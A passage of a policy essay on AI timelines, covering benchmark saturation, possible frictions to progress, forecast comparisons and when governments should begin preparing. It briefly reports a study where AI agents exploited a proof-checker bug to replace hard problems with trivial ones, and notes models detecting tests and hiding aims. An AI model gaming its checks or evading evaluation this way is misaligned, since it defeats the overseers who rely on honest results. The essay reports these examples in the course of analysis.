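FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. When Tier 4, its hardest set, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated because it could no longer distinguish between strong models. AI had also moved beyond benchmark problems. Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the same month that an internal model had produced a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite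 time, which would solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem.

These histories show that a low score is poor evidence of a lasting limit. AI systems took more than four years to get from GPT-3's score of zero to a high score on the first ARC-AGI test. They took only about eighteen months to reach a high score on ARC-AGI-2, fourteen months on FrontierMath Tier 4 and eight months on ARC-AGI-3.

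These results do not show that the old methods were enough, because OpenAI had trained o3, unlike GPT-4o, to reason at length before answering. The prize organisers may therefore have been right that AI needed new ideas, and wrong only about how long those ideas would take. Similarly, the claim that "current methods" cannot produce human-level AI could be true of today's methods without being much evidence about those in use two years from now.

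The scores also don't rule out a remaining limit. The tasks in both tests are short compared with most jobs, and a computer can mark the answers, which makes them unusually good targets for training. Neither test requires a system to retain what it learns for months, an ability GPT-5 lacked. The thirty-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that some of its success depended on the set-up around the model.

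### What could still stall progress

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists seven frictions that might slow or stop AI progress. The paper is mainly about what happens after human-level AI, but most of the seven could also prevent companies from reaching it. The researchers regard the importance of each friction as an open question.

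Current methods may be inadequate. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach of training a large network mostly on human data, refining it and then freezing it will not reach human-level AI without additions. The missing pieces include the ability to keep learning and to make reliable decisions in changing situations. Researchers may be able to add these one at a time. But some faults, such as invented facts and vulnerability to malicious instructions, might come from learning on a fixed collection of data. If so, developers might have to start again with a different approach. These gaps are not known barriers, because so far there is no reason to think that nobody can fill them.

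Data could run short sooner. Estimates suggest that developers will exhaust high-quality text later this decade, and models that train naively on their own output tend to stop improving or get worse. One way around this is to have a model use extra computing power to improve its answers, then train the next model on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go in roughly this way, by playing against itself. The approach should work best where a computer can check which answers are better, and it is less clear how well it would work in areas such as legal advice or management.

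Money and energy are harder to replace. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, and that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Spending cannot grow at that rate forever, but they estimate that even if it stopped growing, better chips and more efficient algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work by a factor of four each year. Work that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years. A shortage of money would therefore probably slow progress a good deal without ending it. This conclusion is less certain because the improvements in chips and algorithms must themselves depend to some extent on spending.

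Research may also get harder as people use up the easy ideas. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that, given current trends in effective computing power, a company could multiply its automated researchers by 18 in little more than a year at no extra cost. Their reply holds only if AI can do the research, and Epoch AI found in October 2026 that two leading models could not invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

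Developers also need a way to tell whether a new system is better than the last. In one study, researchers had AI agents prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. A developer who trained on those results would have rewarded cheating. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because people become less able to check the answers.

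The "abstraction barrier" is the most speculative item on the list. It is the hypothesis that systems trained on human ideas can recombine them but cannot form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model could work out general relativity if developers trained it on an equally large body of text that contained only the science known before Newton. On this view, models have saturated benchmarks so quickly because they have mastered what people already know and can check, and their progress might slow sharply beyond that. The Navier–Stokes proof is some evidence against a strict version of the hypothesis, but in mathematics people had already defined the concepts and the standard of proof. If the barrier is real, it would mostly limit AI beyond the human level. It could also leave AI short of that level in one respect, since a few people do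 form new concepts.

The last friction is a deliberate slowdown, through regulation or after a public backlash. Chalmers, too, thought that people's choices were the thing most likely to stop AI. But the prospect of a slowdown is a poor reason for governments to ignore AI, because a government that expects to stop it in time has to notice when it needs to act.

### Is this an argument from ignorance?

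The fact that nobody has shown something to be impossible does not prove that it is possible. In 1700 nobody could have explained why a perpetual motion machine was impossible, because physicists did not work out the laws of thermodynamics until the nineteenth century. There is an important difference between the two cases, because inventors of perpetual motion machines never got any closer, whereas AI systems keep doing more of what people can do. But the example shows that a real barrier can stay hidden for a long time.

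Failing to find something is evidence that it isn't there only to the extent that the search would have found it. If no patient in a drug trial develops liver damage, a doctor learns much more when the trial had 30,000 patients than when it had 30.

Bayes's rule makes this precise. Let *b* be the probability you gave to a barrier before anyone looked, and *d* the probability that people would have found it by now if it existed. If they have found nothing, the probability of a barrier becomes

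*b*(1 − *d*) / [*b*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *b*)].

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you thought a barrier was as likely as not, and that if one existed, people had a 60 per cent chance of finding it by now. Out of 100 possible worlds, 50 contain a barrier, and people would have found it in 30 of them. No one has found a barrier, which rules out those 30 and leaves 20 worlds with a hidden barrier and 50 with none. The probability of a barrier therefore falls from 50 to about 29 per cent. It would fall only to about 47 per cent if the chance of finding a barrier was 10 per cent, and to about 5 per cent if the chance was 95 per cent.

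A great deal therefore depends on *d*, which differs for each kind of barrier. Philosophers and mathematicians have looked for a barrier in principle for over seventy years, but proofs of impossibility are very hard to find even when they exist. Computer scientists have tried for more than fifty years to prove that P does not equal NP, without success. The lack of a proof against human-level AI is therefore only modest evidence that it is possible, and most of the evidence comes from the existence of the brain.

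Researchers usually discover a method's limits by running into them. They have pushed current methods very hard, so they would probably have noticed a limit at the scales they have tried, but not one that appears only in systems ten times larger. A company that found a limit might also keep quiet to avoid alarming investors. Critics and rivals have an incentive to publicize it, but they cannot always see the evidence.

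Shortages are the easiest barriers to foresee, since people can count power stations and chip factories and estimate how much text exists. If nobody can identify a shortage that would halt progress within the next year or two, there probably isn't one. The lack of a known shortage is much weaker evidence that none will halt progress within the next ten years.

A sceptic can accept all this and still think a barrier is likely. Someone who began 90 per cent sure that a barrier exists, and who gave people a 60 per cent chance of having found it by now if it does, should be about 78 per cent sure after learning that no one has. That leaves a 22 per cent chance that nothing stands in the way. This is not the same as the chance that human-level AI arrives by any particular date, because people can fail for a very long time at something that is possible.

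## What follows from not knowing when

Even if nothing prevents human-level AI, building it could take three years or a century. The argument's third premise is that the date is uncertain and nobody can rule out an early one. Most people accept that the date is uncertain, but some take this as a reason to put the subject aside, while others talk as if AGI were about to arrive.

### How far apart the forecasts are

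Sarma and colleagues reviewed the forecasts for RAND in early 2026, covering surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolated trends. They give no date of their own because they think the evidence is too weak to support one. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, which was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Their date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116, but it was still 69 years later than their date for HLMI, although the two are defined almost identically. Sarma and colleagues report that even presenting the same definition differently can move the estimate by 10 to 15 years.

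Other methods tend to give earlier dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" model uses the brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it might take to train a human-level system, then estimates when developers will be able to afford that much. Cotra's median was around 2050 in 2020 and around 2040 in 2022. Analysts who put newer trends into such models get dates around 2030.

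*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives more recent figures from a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). In April and May 2026, the institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour, and most of the panel must agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

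If there is an 80 per cent chance that the milestone comes this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40 per cent, not 50. It would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s. The experts also put a quarter of the chance before 2039, so the chance by then is about 20 per cent. These conversions are rough because they combine medians from separate questions.

The AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This means a system good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with only the best human ones. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance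 that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* shows that three of its researchers moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them moved their dates earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

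Less than three months later they changed their minds, mainly because of a report by METR. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI itself had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4 per cent.

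This is a reason to take the new evidence seriously but to doubt the new forecast's precision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He worries that some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had already said.

### Which disagreements are about definitions

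Some of these forecasts do not conflict, because they concern different events. An AI that is superhuman at AI research might be unable to do much else. A prediction market needs a test that somebody can apply on a given day, so its version of AGI is usually easier to reach than human-level AI. Definitions can also shift within a single work, even a careful one. Sarma and colleagues define HLMI in their summary as machines that outperform people at every task, but in a later chapter as systems that can do most professions as well as a typical person.

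But different definitions do not fully explain why the forecasts differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a slightly later date than the survey respondents, even though its milestone, unlike HLMI, excludes physical work and so should come sooner. The panel also answered more than two years after them, when AI was much more capable. The two groups evidently had different expectations.

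Forecasts can depend heavily on who is asked. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, among people who took part in the group's previous forecasting exercise. A median can also move between two surveys because different people answered, even if nobody changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem on one question by comparing the same 264 people over nine months. It asked them how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Their expectations rose modestly, with the experts' average going from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

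The sharpest disagreement is between two forecasts of similar milestones. Lifland and colleagues think there is about an even chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. The panel's experts gave a somewhat easier milestone about a one-in-five chance by 2039. The panel answered before the METR report, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

People also disagree about clearly defined events. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance, while another quarter gave only 30 per cent. OpenAI has since announced a proof for one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, so the more optimistic group now looks closer to the truth.

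Most of the forecasts differ on two substantive questions. The first is whether developers can reach human-level AI by extending current methods or need a fundamentally new approach. The second is how much AI research will speed up once AI does more of it. If each generation of systems helps build the next one faster, a few years of ordinary progress could take months, though the growing difficulty of research could offset some of that gain. Sarma and colleagues add a third question, how quickly people will adopt the technology, but this mainly affects forecasts of economic change.

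Forecasters' track records have not settled when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted the year's developments about equally well. People can therefore agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI.

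Experts have often been too cautious when forecasting AI's performance on particular tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a benchmark of hard programming problems to reach 33 per cent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed. In April 2026, the panel's experts gave a median forecast that by the end of the year AI would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, up from 1.5 hours at the time. Less than three weeks later, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos.

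Experts may also be too cautious in predicting human-level AI, but systems could beat every forecast on programming tests and still be held back by something harder to measure.

### Which signals are worth trusting

Sarma and colleagues rank six common signals by robustness, which they judge by how consistent and independent each signal is. A signal with a high rating may still predict the date inaccurately.

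| Signal | Robustness | What it indicates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in computing power | High | The physical resources available for training | More computing power may not be enough |
| Capital investment | High | The industry's belief in near-term progress | Investors can be wrong together |
| Forecasts moving earlier | High | The direction in which expectations are changing | Definitions differ, and the people who make forecasts are not a representative group |
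| Scaling laws continuing to hold | Medium | Whether more data and computing power still improve performance | The pattern could break if methods or tests change |
| Specific dates | Low | One method's best guess | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the date a long way |
| Forecasts of economic effects | Low | Possible changes in growth and employment | No agreement across disciplines, and adoption is hard to predict |

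Changes in a survey's forecasts from year to year can be informative even when the forecast dates are wrong, if the survey's bias stays about the same. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high still shows whether you are gaining weight.

The high rating for this signal still seems a little generous. Forecasters read each other's work and react to the same new models, so ten forecasts that move together may be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Forecasts may also influence investment, and so the progress they predict. A study of 95 predictions also found that they tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. The survey date of 2047 fits that pattern, since it was 24 years away in 2023, but the Metaculus date of 2033 does not, since it was only seven years away in early 2026.

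### What the years already spent can tell us

Another approach ignores current AI systems entirely. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) considers someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop took place, and has since learned only that people have kept trying to build AGI and have not yet succeeded. Davidson asks what probability that person should give to AGI by 2036, defining AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

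The method treats the history of AI as a series of trials. In the simplest version, each calendar year is one trial, and every trial has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster needs a starting estimate of that chance, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability, and a rule for lowering the estimate after each failure.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace devised such a rule to work out how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations. After three sunrises, the chance of a fourth is therefore four out of five.

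The rule gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. But it assumes the first trial has an even chance of success, so in 1956 it would have given a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. Those probabilities are absurdly high, as they would be for most other ambitious technologies.

Davidson keeps the rule but chooses a lower starting point. A first-trial probability of 1/300 amounts to imagining one success in 300 earlier trials. After *n* real failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(300 + *n*). To find the chance of success within the next *k* years, first multiply together the chances of failing in each of them. Most of the terms cancel, and subtracting the result from one gives

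*k* / (300 + *n* + *k* − 1).

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 was 16/379, or about 4 per cent. If we count 2021 to 2026 as six more failures, the chance for 2027 to 2036 is 10/379, or about 2.6 per cent. It is lower almost entirely because fewer years are left, since six more failures make very little difference to someone who expected the work to take centuries.

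The effect of the 64 failures depends on the starting estimate. They lower the yearly chance only slightly, from 1/300 to 1/364, but someone who had started at 1/20 would have to come down to 1/84. Long failure is therefore strong evidence against the views of early optimists such as Herbert Simon, and weak evidence against the views of people who never expected quick success.

The result depends mostly on the first-trial probability, which the formula does not determine. To choose it, Davidson considers what first-trial probability would be reasonable for broader classes of technology, such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He arrives at a preferred range of 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of about 1 to 9 per cent.

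Counting each year as one trial may also be wrong, because AI research now involves far more people and computing power than it did in the 1960s. Davidson therefore tries counting each fixed percentage increase in researchers' time or computing power as a trial. Both are growing quickly, so many more trials fall between 2021 and 2036. The central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4 per cent to 8 per cent with trials based on researchers' time, and to 15 per cent with trials based on computing power. After combining the versions and allowing a 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson gets a central estimate of 8 per cent. Other plausible choices give anything from 1 to 18 per cent.

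The method leaves out most of what people would normally consider, including how well AI systems perform, which problems remain and what the companies plan to do next. Davidson excludes this evidence so that the result can serve as a starting point for people to adjust. The adjustment can be large. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2100 is 20 per cent, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, who could take the state of AI into account, gave 80 per cent for a similar milestone.

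One objection is that a "first trial" has no clear meaning. Nobody ran an experiment in 1956 that had a definite chance of producing AGI, and early work may have been a precondition for success, not an attempt at it. Davidson replies that the model does not have to be literally true, because it is a way of choosing a reasonable spread of dates. On this reading, a first-trial probability of 1/300 means that someone in 1956 would have given even odds of success within about 300 years. This makes the probability easier to understand, but it doesn't help us judge whether 300 is the right number.

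Another objection is that planners need a theory of how to make decisions before they can use the result to choose what to do. One planner might use the central figure of 8 per cent in a standard cost-benefit analysis. Another might distrust any single figure and choose a policy that would be tolerable if the true figure were anywhere between 1 and 18 per cent.

### Neither far off nor imminent

Uncertainty about when something will happen usually makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that it will happen soon, even though "nobody knows when it will happen" can sound like a polite way of saying "not soon."

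Suppose two people both forecast the arrival date with a bell curve centred on 2050. The first gives a two-thirds chance that the date falls within five years of 2050. The second is less sure, and gives the same chance that it falls within twenty years. The first person's chance of arrival by 2035 is then about 0.1 per cent, and the second person's is about 23 per cent.

Anyone confident that human-level AI is decades away needs a reason, such as a known barrier or good evidence that the remaining work will be slow. The failure of past forecasts is not such a reason, because it counts against confident predictions of a late date as well as an early one.

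The opposite mistake is to treat an early date as likely because nobody can exclude it. Davidson's lowest estimate gives AGI a 1 per cent chance by 2036, which makes it unlikely but still possible. Ignorance doesn't make the chance fifty-fifty either. Laplace's rule starts from even odds, so someone who applied it in 1956, knowing almost nothing about AI, would have expected success almost at once.

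Uncertainty also makes it harder for people who expect AI to arrive soon to dismiss later dates. Mowshowitz points out that when progress is accelerating, small differences in the rate of acceleration can change the arrival date a lot. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than an arrival in 2027 would allow, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens that year.

Premise 3 therefore looks secure. Even Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out everything AI systems have learned to do, gives a probability of a few per cent for the next ten years. Forecasters who use that evidence mostly give higher probabilities. But the premise does not specify a probability, and a policy that makes sense if the probability is 40 per cent may be wasteful if it is 3 per cent.

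### Why a median is a poor guide for planning

Reports about AI timelines often give only the median of a forecast, which makes forecasts easy to compare. But a government that aimed to be ready by the median date would have an even chance of being late.

A planner needs to know the chance that human-level AI arrives before a particular preparation is ready. If a government starts a ten-year programme at the beginning of 2027, that is the chance of arrival by the end of 2036. Davidson's simplest calculation gives 2.6 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts would presumably give somewhat less than the 20 per cent implied for 2039. Lifland and colleagues would give well over half, unless someone slows development down. For a six-month programme, most people would put the chance of being late close to zero.

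The median doesn't show how much the two imaginary forecasters disagree. Both would report 2050, but one would see a negligible risk that a programme finished in 2035 would be late, while the other would put that risk at almost one in four. A median that assumes success this century also leaves out the chance that success never comes, which matters to anyone deciding whether to pay for something that would be useless in that case.

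Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners do. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They ask whether the event is plausible, whether it would matter, and whether existing plans could cope with it. This is sensible, but planners still need at least a rough idea of the odds to choose between scenarios, because plausible disasters far outnumber those they can prepare for.

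An early date also limits which preparations are worth starting. Sarma and colleagues concede that many of their recommendations will not be ready in time if AGI arrives within a few years. They take this as a reason to begin at once and put quick measures first. A government that thought 2028 likely would therefore want different projects from one that thought 2050 likely, and a government that took both dates seriously would need some of each.

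## When it pays to start preparing

Russell's imagined asteroid would call for immediate work because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. The same may be true of preparing for human-level AI.

Russell used the example to answer the leading AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligent machines to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Ng's comparison suggests that the problem is remote and that nobody is trying to bring it about. Russell answers that even a remote problem can need early work, and that people are already putting enormous resources into building such machines. He thinks a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

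In *Human Compatible*, Russell also imagines a superior alien civilisation that emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. Humanity replies automatically that it is out of the office. In a Time magazine profile, Henshall reports that Russell became more hopeful in 2023 and said humanity had "returned to the office" after more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.

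The case for preparing is easier to make for the aliens than for AI, because the aliens have promised to come. But Russell's argument does not depend on AI arriving soon. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes him as giving a timeline of about eighty years, which he calls more conservative than that of the typical AI researcher. His argument does require a reason to think that preparation will, or at least might, be slow.

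### A rule for starting early

The lead time of a preparation is the time from the decision to begin until it works. Warning time is the time between a signal that people would act on and the event it warns of. If the warning time is longer than the lead time, a government can safely wait for the signal. With a year's warning, it could wait to start a six-month security upgrade, but not an eight-year programme to train inspectors.

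Starting now is better than waiting if

*P* × *e* × *L* > *C*, where

- *P* is the chance that human-level AI comes with less warning time than the lead time;
- *L* is the loss from being unprepared for it;
- *e* is the share of that loss that early work would avert;
- *C* is the extra cost of starting now instead of waiting.

*P* depends on how much warning there is before human-level AI arrives, not just on how early it arrives. If it arrived in 2045 without any warning, that would count towards *P*, but if it arrived in 2030 after three years of clear warning, that would not count for a preparation that takes one year.

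*L* includes lost benefits as well as direct harm. Russell points out that the nuclear industry added capacity between 1991 and 2010 at about a tenth of its rate just before the Chernobyl accident. People who want the benefits of AI therefore have their own reason to prepare for accidents.

*C* is usually smaller than the full price of the preparation, because a government that waits may still have to pay for it later. But *C* also includes the risk of spending money on the wrong thing.

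Suppose, using invented numbers, that *L* is 100 and *C* is 1. If early work would avert a fifth of the loss (*e* = 0.2), starting now is worthwhile when *P* is above 5 per cent. If early work would avert only a fiftieth (*e* = 0.02), *P* has to be above 50 per cent.

Suppose that the preparation takes five years, that nobody expects more than a year's warning, and that the government is planning for the years up to 2050. *P* is then roughly the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2050. Davidson's simplest formula puts this at about 6 per cent, while the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts imply about 40 per cent for a similar milestone. These forecasts are very different, but in this example both imply that the government should start now if *e* is 0.2 and wait if *e* is 0.02. People who seem to disagree about dates may therefore actually disagree about whether early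 work would help.

Dates still matter, partly because they affect *e*. A five-year programme that begins in 2027 may avert very little if human-level AI arrives in 2028.

A government can also use the rule to decide whether to delay by one year. Starting the five-year programme in 2028 instead of 2027 matters only if human-level AI arrives during the extra year before the programme is ready. On Davidson's simplest formula, the chance of that is about 1 in 400. The relevant comparison is between this chance and the money saved by a year's delay, which is only a fraction of the programme's cost. A government that used the full cost in this comparison every year would keep delaying and never start.

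Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, uses a similar calculation to estimate how much the United States should spend. He multiplies the effectiveness of spending by the size of the risk and the value of the lives at stake. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, around 180 times what the average American consumes in a year. Jones takes a 1 per cent risk of extinction and assumes that a 1 per cent increase in spending would reduce that risk by a hundredth of a per cent of its size. Multiplying this effectiveness (0.01) by the 1 per cent risk and by 180 gives 1.8 per cent, which is roughly the share of its income the country should spend on reducing the risk.

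In Jones's full model, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of this avoidable risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for a decade. But this result depends heavily on the assumed effectiveness of spending, for which there is very little evidence. If a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 per cent of the avoidable risk, with the other assumptions unchanged, the model's equation implies that the country should spend nothing. The model also leaves out the option of waiting to learn more before choosing what to spend the money on.

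### What waiting buys

Later work is usually better informed, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take. The philosopher Toby Ord called this problem "nearsightedness" in 2014. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer, then find that another kind mattered more or that the industry would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research on a distant risk was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

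Waiting can also be valuable when a decision is hard to reverse. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. You cannot get the wilderness back once you build, so waiting keeps both options open. If you expect to learn more, building now is worthwhile only if the expected benefits exceed the costs by more than the value of keeping the choice open.

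Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government could spend 10 on a laboratory designed to test one kind of AI. The laboratory will be worth 25 if that kind of AI becomes important and nothing if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If the government builds now, its expected net gain is 2.5. If it waits to find out, it will build only if that kind of AI becomes important, and its expected net gain is 7.5. The difference of 5 is part of *C*. Building now is the better choice only if the chance of finding out too late is more than two in three.

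A small trial can be better than either building at full scale or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes this argument about companies deciding when to adopt AI. A company that runs a pilot learns how the technology works in its own business and can still choose a different system later, while one that only waits keeps its flexibility but builds no capability. Governments could similarly hire a few specialists before they fund an institute, or draft emergency powers without yet passing them.

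The paper also repeats a warning from earlier work that such options are valuable only if you will be able to use them. A government that would get one year of warning but need eight years to act does not have an option to act later.

Another argument for waiting, which applies particularly to AI, is that future AI systems may be able to do the preparatory work faster and better than people can now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts this for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, paying people to search for new drugs by hand has limited value, because their results will only matter until the AI arrives. The paper also suggests that most preparation for advanced nanotechnology can wait, though it suggests having a few people develop expertise in the subject.

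### What waiting can close off

Waiting keeps a government's money available, but it can make the technology itself harder to change. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described the problem in 1980. Early on, people can change a technology easily but do not know what changes it needs. By the time they know, it is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900, for example, cities could have planned for cars at little cost, but few people foresaw the traffic. Now that the traffic is obvious, entire suburbs depend on driving.

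Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. This fits well with the argument from option value, but it means asking which options a delay would close as well as which it would preserve.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI systems are improving quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, does not recommend particular policies, so it leaves governments to decide how much evidence is enough.

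Governments may also learn less by waiting than they hope. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so pre-release tests could miss dangerous abilities.

The first edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), applied the dilemma to the possibility that people lose control of AI. If that risk is substantial, reducing it will take a lot of technical research and a lot of work to build the capacity to test and govern AI. Waiting until the danger is clear might not leave enough time for this. The report limits this claim to cases where progress is extremely rapid and AI systems commonly hide their real aims.

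Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), tries to distinguish risks that need early preparation from those that can be addressed later. For most risks, it favors releasing a technology in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. But this does not work for a harm so severe that it must not happen even once. During the Manhattan Project, for example, some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they had to rule this out by calculation before the first test.

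The plan is therefore to work now on severe risks that could come from foreseeable improvements, and to defer work on those that would need abilities not yet in sight. The plan puts AI-assisted cyberattacks in the first group because by 2025 an AI had found a previously unknown weakness in real software. That choice looks wise given Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from release a year later.

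The risks the plan defers include "goal drift", in which an AI's aims change as it learns from new experience. One reason for deferring it was that AI systems seemed far from learning new skills as efficiently as people do, the ability the ARC-AGI puzzles are supposed to test. Since then, in only about a year and a half, AI has almost mastered the second version of those puzzles. This weakens a reason for putting the problem off, though it does not show that goal drift is now a serious danger. Deferring a risk is reasonable only if someone keeps checking whether the reasons still hold, as the plan recommends.

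The plan also assumes that AI will not improve in large sudden jumps and that safety research can speed up along with the rest of AI research. If either assumption is wrong, people may not have enough time to deal with the deferred risks.

Some early measures can ease the dilemma by producing the missing evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing rules that would make companies more transparent for lack of evidence is counterproductive. This seems right as long as the rules impose little burden and would reveal something useful, but it does not justify every rule described as a transparency measure.

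### Which work is best done early

Ord's concern about nearsightedness applies mostly to detailed work on particular dangers. He argued that some other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. It is better to redirect a large effort early if it is heading in the wrong direction. Skills and better organisations are useful for longer if people build them sooner. Early work that attracts more money or researchers can increase the total effort many times over. Money, skills and influence also remain useful if the danger turns out to be different from what people expected.

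He was less sure about another reason to start early, which is that some research has to happen in sequence. Builders cannot start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before they finish the ninth, and hiring more builders does not change that. If safety research is similar, a late increase in funding could not fully make up for lost years.

Ord recommended spending the next decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and more of the following decades on specific research. He based this partly on surveys that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, from which he inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. But a 50% chance by 2040 leaves a real chance that it arrives much earlier.

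Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that uncertainty about timelines is a reason to do more specific research early. If AI comes soon, only the people working today can help make it safe, whereas many more will have had the chance if it comes late. Extra work usually matters more when less has been done, so an hour spent on the early scenario may be worth more even though that scenario is less likely.

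Cotton-Barratt tested this with two simple models comparing AI that arrives within 20 years to AI that arrives in the following 50. In both models, the chance of solving the safety problem rises by the same amount each time the total work doubles, so going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200.

The first model assumes that work done today does not affect how much others do later. To compare the value of work on the two scenarios, it multiplies three ratios. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates, and the medians were as follows:

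- AI within 20 years was 0.22 times as likely as AI in the later period.
- Current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, because people could see it more clearly.
- The later scenario would eventually receive 10 times as much work.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent increase today keeps the total 1 per cent higher from then on. Its result depends only on the ratio of probabilities and the amount of work already done, which was three times as large for the later scenario. This gives 0.66, so work on the later scenario is about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early one.

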